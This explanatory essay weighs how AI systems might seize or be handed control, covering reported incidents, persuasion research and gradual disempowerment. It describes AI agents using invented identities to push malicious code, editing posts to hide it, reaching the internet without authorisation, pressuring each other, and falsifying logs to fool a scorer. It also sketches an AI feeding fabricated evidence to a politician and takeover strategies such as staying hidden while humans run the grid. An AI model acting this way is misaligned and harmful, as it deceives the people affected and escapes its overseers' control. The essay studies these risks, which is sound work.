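In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive people, but the instructions in some runs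 wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI can't yet tell when the agent was treating the people as real.

A human attacker has succeeded with a very similar plan. In 2024 a software engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, and traced the delay to a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had spent more than two years doing useful work on the project, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that its overworked maintainer was too slow. The maintainer eventually gave Jia Tan the authority to publish new versions.

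Jia Tan won trust through patience and competent work, while the AISI agent tried to manufacture it in a few days. Neither needed charisma. AISI warns that the safety margin was narrow in several cases, because it depended on people's vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. As far as the public record shows, no one has tested a longer campaign by an AI.

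In the Hugging Face attack, the agents persuaded one another. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and during its active periods it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Other agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and talking them into experiments that would probably ruin the recruited agents' own tasks but help the rest. Wijk and colleagues found that recruiters sometimes applied considerable pressure. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that it might do unauthorised harm, then resumed when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

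Leaders did emerge among these agents, although it has been suggested that thousands of copies of one AI might cooperate without one. The leaders organised the work, and other agents joined mostly because they expected the results to be useful to everyone with the same problem. More than 90% of the 533 agents active during the main phase quickly took part, though agents also ignored each other's requests and got in each other's way. Nearly all of them were trying to get the same passing mark, so cooperation on this scale might not survive among agents with different goals.

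### From access to control

An intruder controls a system only if it can keep using the system while the owners try to take it back. The intruder must therefore avoid notice or survive being noticed. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI have published enough dates to show how long their agents went undiscovered.

| Intrusion | Began | Came to light | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models in three organisations | April 2026 | 24 July, about three months later | Anthropic searched its old records |
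| OpenAI agents reaching the internet from OpenAI's systems | 26 May | 19 July, nearly eight weeks later | A security alert at OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | 10–11 July | 16 July at the latest | Hugging Face disclosed it |
| AISI's test agents acting on the internet | 25 July | 28 July | A security alert at AISI |

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed its intruder. OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team saw some of the agents' messages and internet use in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't know what it meant. Hugging Face did better, and had already revoked the credentials OpenAI's agents had used by the time OpenAI asked it to (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI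 accidental attack*, 2026).

All four were discovered, which is mildly reassuring, but an intrusion that nobody noticed wouldn't be in the table. These agents also made little effort to hide from humans. The OpenAI agents did work on falsifying their activity logs, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but the stated purpose in every case they saw was to fool the automated scorer. An AI that meant to deceive its human overseers could use the same skill on them, and nobody has tested how well that would work at the scale of a company or a country.

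Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the tool's traffic is noisy enough to trigger alerts, but it moves so fast that defenders have little time to respond. After discovery, the share of the network an AI holds depends on how fast it retakes machines and how fast defenders clean them. Suppose defenders clean a fifth of the infected machines each day, and the AI retakes a tenth of the clean ones. If c is the share of machines the AI holds, that share stabilizes when 0.2 × c = 0.1 × (1 − c), which leaves the AI with a third of the network. If the defenders repair the weakness and the AI can retake only 1% of clean machines a day, it ends up with about 5%. If it can retake 60% a day, it ends up with three quarters.

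OpenAI had a small version of this race. It rebuilt the system that its agents had been using as a message board, revoked their credentials and restarted its tests. On 8 July, the day it finished rebuilding, agents had found a new way onto the internet. Because the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers, the company could stop the runs once it understood what was happening, and it did. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. An AI that had spread to machines its developer couldn't reach would be much harder to stop, but this hasn't been tested outside laboratories.

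Organisations have recovered from very destructive attacks by humans. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wrecked the computers of the shipping company Maersk, which reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days while its staff handled cargo by hand. Recovery also took luck, because the only surviving copy of one essential set of data was in Ghana, on a machine that a power cut had knocked offline before the malware reached it.

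People can also counter a cyberattack by operating equipment by hand or replacing it. In December 2015, hackers used phishing emails to get into power companies in western Ukraine, then cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Technicians drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet had destroyed and continued enriching uranium. In both countries, the attackers damaged machinery but did not gain lasting control.

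Manual operation may not remain a reliable fallback. Companies save money by automating, and technicians who have never run a plant by hand may not be able to start in an emergency. 80,000 Hours expects hacking to become more powerful as people automate more critical infrastructure. An AI could also attack hundreds of power companies at once, making it harder for them to help each other as they normally would. These worries are reasonable, but nobody knows how an attack on that scale would go, because it has never happened.

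Defenders can use AI too. The British government says two pilot programmes have helped it find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in its systems, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. But Kanishka Narayan, the minister who announced plans to expand this work, also called a breach of national defences by AI agents "likely, if not inevitable". His warning concerns only a breach, which is much less serious than a takeover.

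### Soldiers, power stations and spare parts

A reader who commented on the 80,000 Hours article thought that once people discovered a hostile AI, a conventional war would follow between the AI and the rest of the planet. The reader expected the AI to lose such a war today, because it needs electricity to survive and humans don't, and because nearly all military equipment has some manual parts. For example, a hacker can't drive a tank that needs a crew. The reader acknowledged that this might change, and uncrewed drones are already changing it.

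An AI might get further by forging orders to the crew. But commanders could telephone one another to check, as they could with a faked coup announcement, and armed forces authenticate important orders because they expect enemies to forge them. The AI could more quietly delay supplies or corrupt the maps and target lists that honest officers rely on. That could paralyse an army, but it would not give the AI troops to command.

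Data centres need continuous power, which depends on people to fuel and operate power stations and to repair lines after storms. An AI that killed everyone, or frightened the workers away, would soon lose the grid. Its chips would last longer. If an AI ran on a million chips and a tenth of those still working failed each year, it would have about 350,000 after ten years, even if nobody made new ones. So the AI could run for years without chip factories, but for no more than days or weeks without power workers, unless it had its own generators and something to maintain them.

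Some people who discuss these scenarios think an AI could get by with a few robots. A robot could scavenge parts from an empty civilisation, run on rooftop solar panels that last for decades, and build copies of itself, with the number doubling each time. Others reply that each crude copy would be clumsier than the one before, and that the originals would wear out long before they could make a new chip. Nobody has built a group of machines that can replace all its own parts from scrap, so the doubters' case is stronger for now. An AI that could wait would have little reason to risk relying on so few robots.

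A less exotic option is for the AI to leave humans at work. As long as it stays hidden, power workers will go on running the grid because it's their job and their families need the electricity. If it were discovered, operators could easily cut the supply to one data centre, but shutting down whole regions to reach copies in unknown places would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps. The AI would rely on people needing the same grid, and on wages or threats where that wasn't enough.

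That arrangement would give humans leverage over the AI, since the workers could strike, sabotage the plant or bargain. They would keep that leverage until robots could mine fuel, repair power lines and build more robots. Robots already weld car bodies in large numbers, but people still do most repair and construction work. An AI that hid in computer networks until that changed would risk being discovered. The reader who expected it to lose a war also pointed out that a slow takeover would give rival AIs time to appear.

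Waiting would also require somebody to build an enormous number of robots. The factories would be very hard to hide, but an AI might not need to hide them if companies were already ordering the robots.

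## Could people hand control to an AI because it is useful?

If robots are cheap and reliable, companies will order them without any AI having to persuade them. People may hand over decisions for the same reason. A manager who gets good advice from an AI has a reason to ask it more often and check it less. If enough managers, ministers and generals do this, AI systems could end up running much of what these people are officially in charge of, though nobody set out to give them that power.

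### How trust builds up

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of driving directions. Someone starts by asking an assistant for a route. The assistant is usually right, so they stop checking, and a year later they follow it turn by turn and couldn't find the way alone. They still want to go to the same places, and the assistant never had to argue with them.

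It is often sensible not to check an AI's advice. Suppose an AI gives a minister 1,000 pieces of advice a year, and 1% of them are wrong. Checking one takes an hour, and acting on a wrong one creates 20 hours of clearing up. Checking everything would take 1,000 hours and save only 200. It would save time overall only if more than 5% of the advice were wrong, or if each mistake took more than 100 hours to clear up.

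This reasoning assumes that the errors are honest mistakes, which could occur on any question. A misaligned AI could give good advice 999 times and mislead the minister on the one question that affected its own goals. Its record would look better than an honest adviser's, but would be very poor evidence that its advice on that question could be trusted.

In Oberman's model, reliance grows with use. Reliance, ε, is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Each round of use closes a fraction η of the gap between current and full reliance, while a fraction δ of existing reliance fades, so reliance in the next round is (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε). If someone starts at 10% and each week of use closes 5% of the gap, reliance reaches about 94% after a year if none of it fades. If 5% of it also fades each week, it levels off at 50%.

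An AI could encourage people to hand it control even if it isn't seeking power. Oberman supposes that developers reward an AI for users' approval, and that people who already rely on it rate its answers more highly. In his example, a message that builds dependence is slightly less helpful, so it lowers approval by 0.1 points at first, but it adds about 0.01 points in every later round. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before. Over 15 rounds the later gains add up to about 0.097, which is less than the initial loss. Over 16 rounds they add up to about 0.102, so the AI gets more reward by building dependence. A safety test that used only short conversations would miss this behavior.

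For the same reason, Oberman argues that checking single answers before launch can't limit the harm, since later conversations change how much weight each answer carries. Wiping the AI's memory often enough removes the reward for building dependence, and a fixed cap on its influence limits how much control a person can lose. Neither reverses the effects of bad advice that people have already followed, and both make the AI less useful. These proofs use a simplified model in which people either do what the AI recommends or what they would have done anyway. Real people can also weigh the advice and make their own plan.

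### The adviser who is almost always right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that people will have good reasons to trust what an AI tells them, so the hard part will be noticing that one claim is false. It rejects the common picture of a persuasive AI as a salesman. The post is about very capable systems, which outperform humans at every job that can be done remotely.

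In the post's main example, an AI wants a busy politician to believe that a long-time adviser is secretly undermining him. The politician has learned to listen to the AI. He once dismissed its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, the evidence against the adviser builds up:

- The AI tells the politician directly, in its usual helpful tone.
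- His chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work and is leaving a lot to his own AI.
- A think tank report, which an AI fabricated, shows that the adviser's foreign policy suggestions have been consistently wrong.
- Constituents' emails, some of them fake, demand action on the very issue the adviser told him to ignore.
- When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives him the weakest counterarguments it has.

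The politician in this story does check, but most of his sources trace back to the same AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of the adviser being disloyal start at 1 to 1,000, and that each report is five times as likely if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. Six independent reports would multiply the odds by 5⁶, or 15,625, making disloyalty about 94% likely. If all six repeat one source, they count as a single report, and disloyalty is only about 0.5% likely. A politician who can't tell whether the reports are independent may dismiss a loyal adviser.

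The writer doubts that such an AI could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, but thinks it wouldn't need to. It would only have to succeed occasionally, on particular decisions, while people would have to stay alert all the time. However, the example assumes a lot, including that AI has already reached the think tank, the inbox and the chief of staff, and that nobody else's AI objects. The adviser could also defend himself in person. The writer expects the politician to treat that defense as one argument against many, but this seems less certain when the two have worked together for years.

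A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* objected that human technical advisers are already biased and, for example, exaggerate threats in their own field. These advisers have real influence, but the commenter wouldn't call them "extremely persuasive" and pointed out that democracies have survived them. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause similar problems, unless events became so hard to follow that leaders had to defer to them on nearly everything.

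The writer replied that an AI would have far more reach than a human adviser. It would summarise the politician's documents, advise many of his colleagues too and do much of the thinking that politicians used to do themselves. The writer also accepted that it might not need to be very good at persuasion. The commenter agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to very capable systems but objected, seemingly with good reason, that "persuasion" was an odd name for something that hardly depended on persuasive ability.

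In a typical persuasion test, a chatbot argues with volunteers and researchers measure how far their opinions move. A model could do badly on that test and still be a dangerous adviser, because people might defer to it if it were excellent at forecasting budgets. To measure deference, researchers would have to let people work with an accurate model for weeks, then plant a false claim in its advice and count how many people notice.

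Persuasion and deference also need different remedies. Developers could train a model to avoid emotional appeals and flattery, which might make it less persuasive but would barely reduce people's deference to a model with a good record. Making the model more accurate would increase deference, and no developer will hold back accuracy for that reason. It may be most useful to test whether the model misleads people selectively when it has something to gain.

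### How much people rely on AI now

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school argue that AI adds a third mode of thought to quick intuition and slow deliberation, according to Wharton (2026). They gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant set up to give some wrong answers. Participants accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports that faulty AI lowered accuracy even when people had incentives to get the answer right. People who trusted AI more deferred to it more often.

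People were more independent about their own pensions. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees each chose a portfolio, received an aggressive or cautious recommendation from an AI, and could then revise their choice. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. For example, if one AI had recommended 80% in shares and the other 40%, the final portfolios would have differed by about 15 percentage points. The typical person who revised made only about half of the suggested change and added changes of their own. Oberman's model leaves out this kind of partial reliance.

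In a third experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT, another person or nobody, then decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind measurably changed their decisions, so people can evidently like an adviser without doing what it recommends.

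One explanation for the pattern is that people defer most on puzzles that have a right answer but take effort to solve, less on their own savings, and least on moral choices. The three studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. They also measured the trust people had at the start, and none gave an AI months to build the track record that is supposed to lead people to defer to it.

Real conversations cover longer relationships, though researchers see only parts of them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users sent romantic messages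 exactly as Claude had written them, and a few later regretted it.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm. This fits Oberman's assumption that an AI can win approval by encouraging reliance. Among rated conversations, those with this potential seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear because the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed.

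### Use, deference and dependence

Using an AI is different from deferring to it, and deferring to it falls far short of a takeover. Sharma and colleagues point out that deference isn't harmful in itself. For example, they say, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less in control of their life. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that neither dependence nor temporary delegation amounts to permanent disempowerment.

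| Situation | What a minister does | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Asks an AI for a second opinion and weighs it | Stop asking |
| Deference | Signs what the AI drafts without reading it | Start reading |
| Dependence | Has dismissed the staff who could do the work | Hire and train people, perhaps for years |
| Takeover | Still holds the title but can't change what the AI does | Nothing works |

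Most public evidence about governments concerns their use of AI. In 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked AI tools for a second opinion. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's networks, and that leading models would soon be on every network in the department, including classified ones. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* treats such announcements as a sign that officials already believe what AI tells them, but they show only that officials have access to it.

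Some officials have gone further. As another commenter on the same post recalled, British police banned Israeli fans from a football match partly because of an earlier visit by their team that an AI had made up, and the local police chief resigned. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had often spent about 20 seconds on a bombing target suggested by a program called Lavender before approving it, though they knew the program was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military denied this and said its analysts examined each target independently.

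If the officers' account is accurate, people can defer to a system with a rather poor record. The minister in the earlier calculation would check a system that was wrong 10% of the time, because he would have to clear up its mistakes. The officers, by contrast, were short of time, and the errors harmed the people in the targeted buildings rather than the officers themselves.

### Institutions that stop needing people

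One official's deference to an AI is fairly easy to reverse, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger process that might not be. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions need human work and cooperation to function. If AI replaced that work and cooperation, the institutions would have less reason to serve people.

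In their example, farmers, drivers and baristas provide a cup of coffee because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century. If AI did the work more cheaply, that income would shrink, and companies would gain more by selling to whoever had the money, including other automated companies.

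Governments also need people, because they rely on taxes from workers and on police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

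Nobody has to plan this, and no AI has to be charming or even want power. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision falls behind one that doesn't, much as Patel expects automated firms to outcompete others. The companies that gain can then lobby against laws that would slow them down. Armed forces face the same pressure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will come to see refusing faster, cheaper AI as irresponsible. It proposes that countries insist that their adversaries keep humans in control. A soldier like Petrov can disobey an order or doubt an alarm, which also benefits the rival country.

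The fullest criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax whatever AIs earn. The likely result is therefore a small group of very powerful humans. The writer finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would also lose power if truthful AI advisers were warning them, especially since they are few enough to coordinate. The writer guesses that a disaster in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

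Defenders of the argument reply that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though he has no say in how the government spends it. But English kings resisted losing their power. Parliament's side beheaded one in 1649, and another fled an invasion in 1688. If the people at the top of a modern state resisted as hard, the process would look much more like an ordinary takeover.

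The critic also thinks it could be a mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is aligned and more competent than people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) partly supports this by describing how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient under anaesthetic gives up control of the operation but still gets what he wanted from it. However, he chose the surgeon, and other people can hold the surgeon to account. Handing over a government is riskier because the AI might end up in charge of holding itself to account.

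Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios treat people as passive. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely. The Hollywood writers won limits on how studios could use AI, but the British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and the machines stayed. The studios still needed writers, and strikes would become less effective as the need for people declined.

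### What would make people withdraw trust

People can quickly turn against a machine once they see it fail. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors became less willing to use it, even when it had beaten a human forecaster. The football ban lost credibility in a similar way. Anyone could look up whether the earlier match had taken place, but a claim that an adviser is disloyal is much harder to check.

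Rival AI systems could help check claims like that. Suppose the minister's AI makes ten honest mistakes and tells one lie in 1,000 pieces of advice, and a second AI reviews all 1,000 and makes ten mistakes of its own. If their errors don't overlap, the two disagree 21 times. At an hour per claim, the minister can investigate the disagreements in 21 hours, instead of spending 1,000 hours checking everything.

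This works only if the second AI has its own sources and isn't cooperating with the first. It also works best on questions of fact. In the pension study, two leading models gave substantially different recommendations from identical information. On matters of judgment, then, the minister might face hundreds of disagreements and have no way to tell which of them involved a lie. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that if he saw two AIs argue, he might distrust both, pick a favourite or dismiss the episode as a glitch. The paper predicts that politicians who become distrustful will fall behind those who don't.

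The same post recommends placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies, and avoiding large shared memories that would let copies of one AI coordinate across a government. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expresses less concern about timing, suggesting that because the process would be slow, people could better understand and respond to the problems once they started to appear.

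People can take work back from an AI only if they can still do it themselves. Airlines have faced a small version of this problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could erode the skills pilots would need when it failed.

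## Would an AI be bad with people?

An adviser with a good record doesn't need much tact, but hiring strangers, bluffing a guard or bargaining with a landlord takes more. Many people assume an AI would be hopeless at these tasks, however skilled it was at technical work. They imagine it could design a virus but couldn't persuade anyone to unlock the laboratory. This is the opposite of imagining a superhuman demagogue, and anyone who believes it will find most takeover stories implausible.

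The idea that an AI would be bad with people comes from a stereotype about humans. In *The Power of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that the word "intelligence" often makes people think of book smarts, such as a chess grandmaster who can't get a date or a professor who couldn't survive outside a university. He also mentions *Rain Man*, a film about an autistic man with an extraordinary memory. Someone who thinks of intelligence this way would expect a superintelligence to be even more socially awkward than the professor.

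### Charisma and kidneys

Yudkowsky replies that people who say success takes more than intelligence talk "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a web page that accompanies his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument. It accepts that many of the most successful people are charismatic politicians or pop stars, and that nerds don't run the world. But the book uses "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice, which includes the ability to move a crowd to tears as well as to design a bridge.

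Much of a person's charm consists of what they say and do, and when. The brain produces that behaviour by processing information, so some process exists that turns what a speaker notices about an audience into the right words. No known law of physics limits that process to brains. Anyone who thinks a machine could in principle do a scientist's work therefore needs a specific reason to think it could never do the work of a politician.

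But charisma also comes from things other than behaviour, such as height, good looks or a famous victory like Napoleon's. An AI can generate a handsome face for a video call, but it can't easily give itself a past that people admire.

A larger problem is that showing a machine could have this skill doesn't show that a particular AI will have it. Human brains produce both chess moves and conversation, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 without being able to hold a conversation. The book's web page avoids the problem by defining "artificial intelligence" to mean the full set of human abilities, including oratory. That is a legitimate definition, but it makes such an AI good with people by definition, so this is not a discovery. Whether developers will build a system with all of these abilities, or one with most of them and a few large gaps, remains an open question.

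### Where would the skill come from?

James Fodor, who doubted that an AI could inspire the loyalty Napoleon did, also asked how it would learn to handle people. Humans learn social skills over years of living among other humans, and many clever, wealthy people never learn them well. Fodor saw no obvious reason for developers to build the ability in. He also thought it poorly suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. A chess program can play itself a million times, and each game has a clear result, but tact can't be scored that way. He objected to writers who define an advanced AI as socially skilled and then build a takeover story on that definition.

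Fodor wrote in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. One reader answered that future AIs would pick up the skill by reading the whole internet and chatting to millions of people. The reader added that if a system couldn't extend its abilities to new tasks, such as manipulating people, perhaps it shouldn't count as generally intelligent. The second reply is another definition, but the first describes how developers actually train language models.

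Developers begin by training a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, including novels, advice columns, forum arguments and customer complaints. The model can more easily predict what a passenger will write after an airline's third apology if it registers that she is furious and that another apology will make things worse. Next, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This is reinforcement learning with human approval as the reward, so it trains the model to be tactful to some extent.

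Human ratings are a crude training signal for social skill. Raters mostly judge a single reply or a short exchange, while a politician may need years to find out whether he has won someone's loyalty. Approval also rewards pleasing people, which is different from judging them well. And a model that talks to millions of people learns nothing lasting from them unless its developer later trains it on the records. So training on ratings answers Fodor's question about where social skill could come from, but it gives little reason to expect a model to be equally good at every kind.

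### Mathematics is easier than people

Another argument that an AI would be bad with people comes from evolution. Our ancestors probably left more children if they could win allies and mates by talking, so natural selection has had a very long time to make humans good at persuasion. It has had almost no time to make them good at mathematics, which gave no such advantage. Machines should overtake people first at the tasks people are least adapted to, as pocket calculators had done in arithmetic by the 1970s. On this argument, superhuman mathematics and programming will arrive long before superhuman persuasion.

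In 2011, the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber strengthened the premise by proposing that human reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to judge the arguments others make. If they are right, people evolved to evaluate arguments as well as make them, and an AI would be trying to persuade people whose ancestors survived many attempts to fool them.

The argument is plausible, but it only concerns the order in which AI gains abilities. If it is right, AI will for a time be far ahead of people at mathematics and roughly level with them socially, not inept. The argument applies best to the conditions humans evolved in, where people talked face to face in small groups that remembered who had lied. It applies less well to writing to 10,000 strangers at once, which our ancestors never did. A language model also starts with a large written record of human persuasion,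 so it doesn't have to rediscover skills that took humans so long to evolve.

The evolutionary argument is about persuasion, which researchers can test directly. They have also tested whether models can understand emotions, pass for human, bargain and catch liars.

### Emotions on paper

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) tested six models on five multiple-choice tests of emotional intelligence that psychologists use on people. In one item, a colleague you like has just lost his job and starts crying ten minutes before you have a meeting, and you have to choose what to do from five options. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when they were first developed.

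| What the test asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| What someone in a distressing situation should do | 78% | 52% |
| Which emotion a situation would cause | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions a character in a longer story feels | 85% | 67% |
| Which thoughts would help you handle your own feelings at work | 86% | 56% |
| How to deal with a colleague's or client's feelings | 75% | 45% |

The human figures come mostly from university students. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the original tests (two of them shortened) to British and American adults, who averaged 62%. This narrows the gap but leaves it large. The models may have seen some questions during training, because the full lists for at least three of the tests are public. But they did just as well on the test of handling one's own feelings, whose questions are under copyright, so memorization is unlikely to explain the whole result.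 ChatGPT-4 could also write new tests that were about as difficult for people as the originals.

The last test in the table checks whether the models simply choose the kindest answer. Each of five approaches, from giving way to standing firm, is correct in exactly four of its 20 items, so someone who always gave way would score 20%. On paper, the models could generally identify when kindness was the wrong response, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 68%. But choosing the right answer from a list is easier than acting on it when a customer is pleading for a discount, and a different Claude model lost money in Anthropic's office shop by giving in to its customers.

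Schlegel and colleagues note that people also often do worse in real emotional situations than on a test, because they are tired or in a bad mood. Tiredness and mood don't affect a model, whose lapses seem to have other causes, such as training that makes it too agreeable.

### Passing for human

Awkwardness should show in conversation, and the Turing test can reveal it. The computer scientist Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games of this version with 284 participants, about half of them students and the rest recruited online. Each judge had five minutes to talk to a human and an AI side by side, then said which was the human. A judge who guessed at random would have picked the AI as the human half the time.

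Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they found it more convincing than the real people. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they weren't simply guessing.

Both results depended on instructions to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. When researchers told the models only to convince the judge they were human, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%, both worse than chance. The models could play a part very well, but Jones and Bergen had found the part for them by testing five sets of instructions. Knowing which character will appeal to a given audience is also a social skill, and the models did poorly when that choice was left to them.

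The winning character was shy. Judges cared more about style and the flow of the conversation than about knowledge, and some took ignorance or a typing error as a sign of humanity. Passing as an ordinary person therefore means not standing out, which is nearly the opposite of being charismatic. The ability to pass would help an AI rent a flat or apply for a job by text message. But the typical game lasted only eight messages, and a colleague who exchanged emails with the AI for a year would have many more chances to notice something odd.

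Researchers in Finland expected their language and culture to make it harder for a model to imitate a human. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges got 17 of 36 games right and 16 wrong, and were undecided in three, so the model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance. With so few games, though, the result is also consistent with judges being right nearly two-thirds of the time on average.

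### Haggling

A bargainer has to guess what the other side wants and when it is bluffing, and researchers can measure the outcome in money. Suppose a seller can get $500,000 for a building elsewhere, and a buyer would pay up to $600,000, but neither knows the other's limit. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, so a deal creates $100,000 of gains, which negotiation teachers call the pie.

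In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students from a business school's negotiation course bargain with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a chat window. In 68 games about the price of a property, the students were the sellers and the AI was the buyer, and the AI took 60.3% of the pie on average. In the example above, that would mean a price of about $539,700.

The students did better in a simulated job negotiation, where the two sides could trade salary against other terms, but they had just been coached on that kind of problem. GPT-5, with extra software to help it plan, took 46.2% of the value being divided over 40 games, a shortfall that could be due to chance. GPT-5 bargained competently, though these were mostly course exercises, so the students had less at stake than someone selling a real building.

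In a similar job negotiation, some models did worse than students. Pairs of students reached deals worth 87% of the best possible total, while pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents reached 80% and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents reached 75%. Pairs of GPT-5 agents did better than the students, reaching 96%.

Zhu and colleagues had AIs negotiate with each other in games and used other language models, checked against human judgments, to rate how honest and how reputable each negotiator seemed. Negotiators that lied more than their opponents got a slightly larger share of what was at stake, and those with better reputations got a slightly smaller share. A typical difference in lying or reputation changed the share by only about two percentage points, and the games were one-off, so liars didn't have to worry about meeting the same opponent again.

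AIs can also bargain differently from people while getting similar results. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a study in which groups of people and groups of language models played bargaining games with several players. Both made similar total gains, but the models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while the people conceded less and were rejected more often. An AI that bargains like this would close many deals, but might give up a lot to someone stubborn.

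### Liars and people who lie to machines

Deceiving people and noticing deception are different abilities, and party games such as Werewolf (also called Mafia) test both. A few players are secretly werewolves and know who the other werewolves are, while the villagers know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves eliminate a villager, and each day everyone talks and votes to eliminate a suspect.

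In *CaM-Wolf* (2026), AI agents played Werewolf against each other, and the werewolves won notably more often than the villagers, whichever model the agents used. Werewolves have a built-in advantage because they know which side each player is on, but the paper attributes the size of the gap mainly to the agents' weakness at weighing incomplete information. If that is right, current agents are better at telling lies than at detecting them. But the werewolves may still be poor liars, since the villagers were easy to fool.

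Playing against people would give a better measure, but the format can favour the AI. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) describes a website where one person plays Werewolf with several language models, and players take turns typing speeches. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) argues that fixed turns may help the models and are unlike normal conversation, since nobody can interrupt or jump in with an accusation. It instead compares how easily a detector can identify the guilty players in transcripts of human games and AI games.

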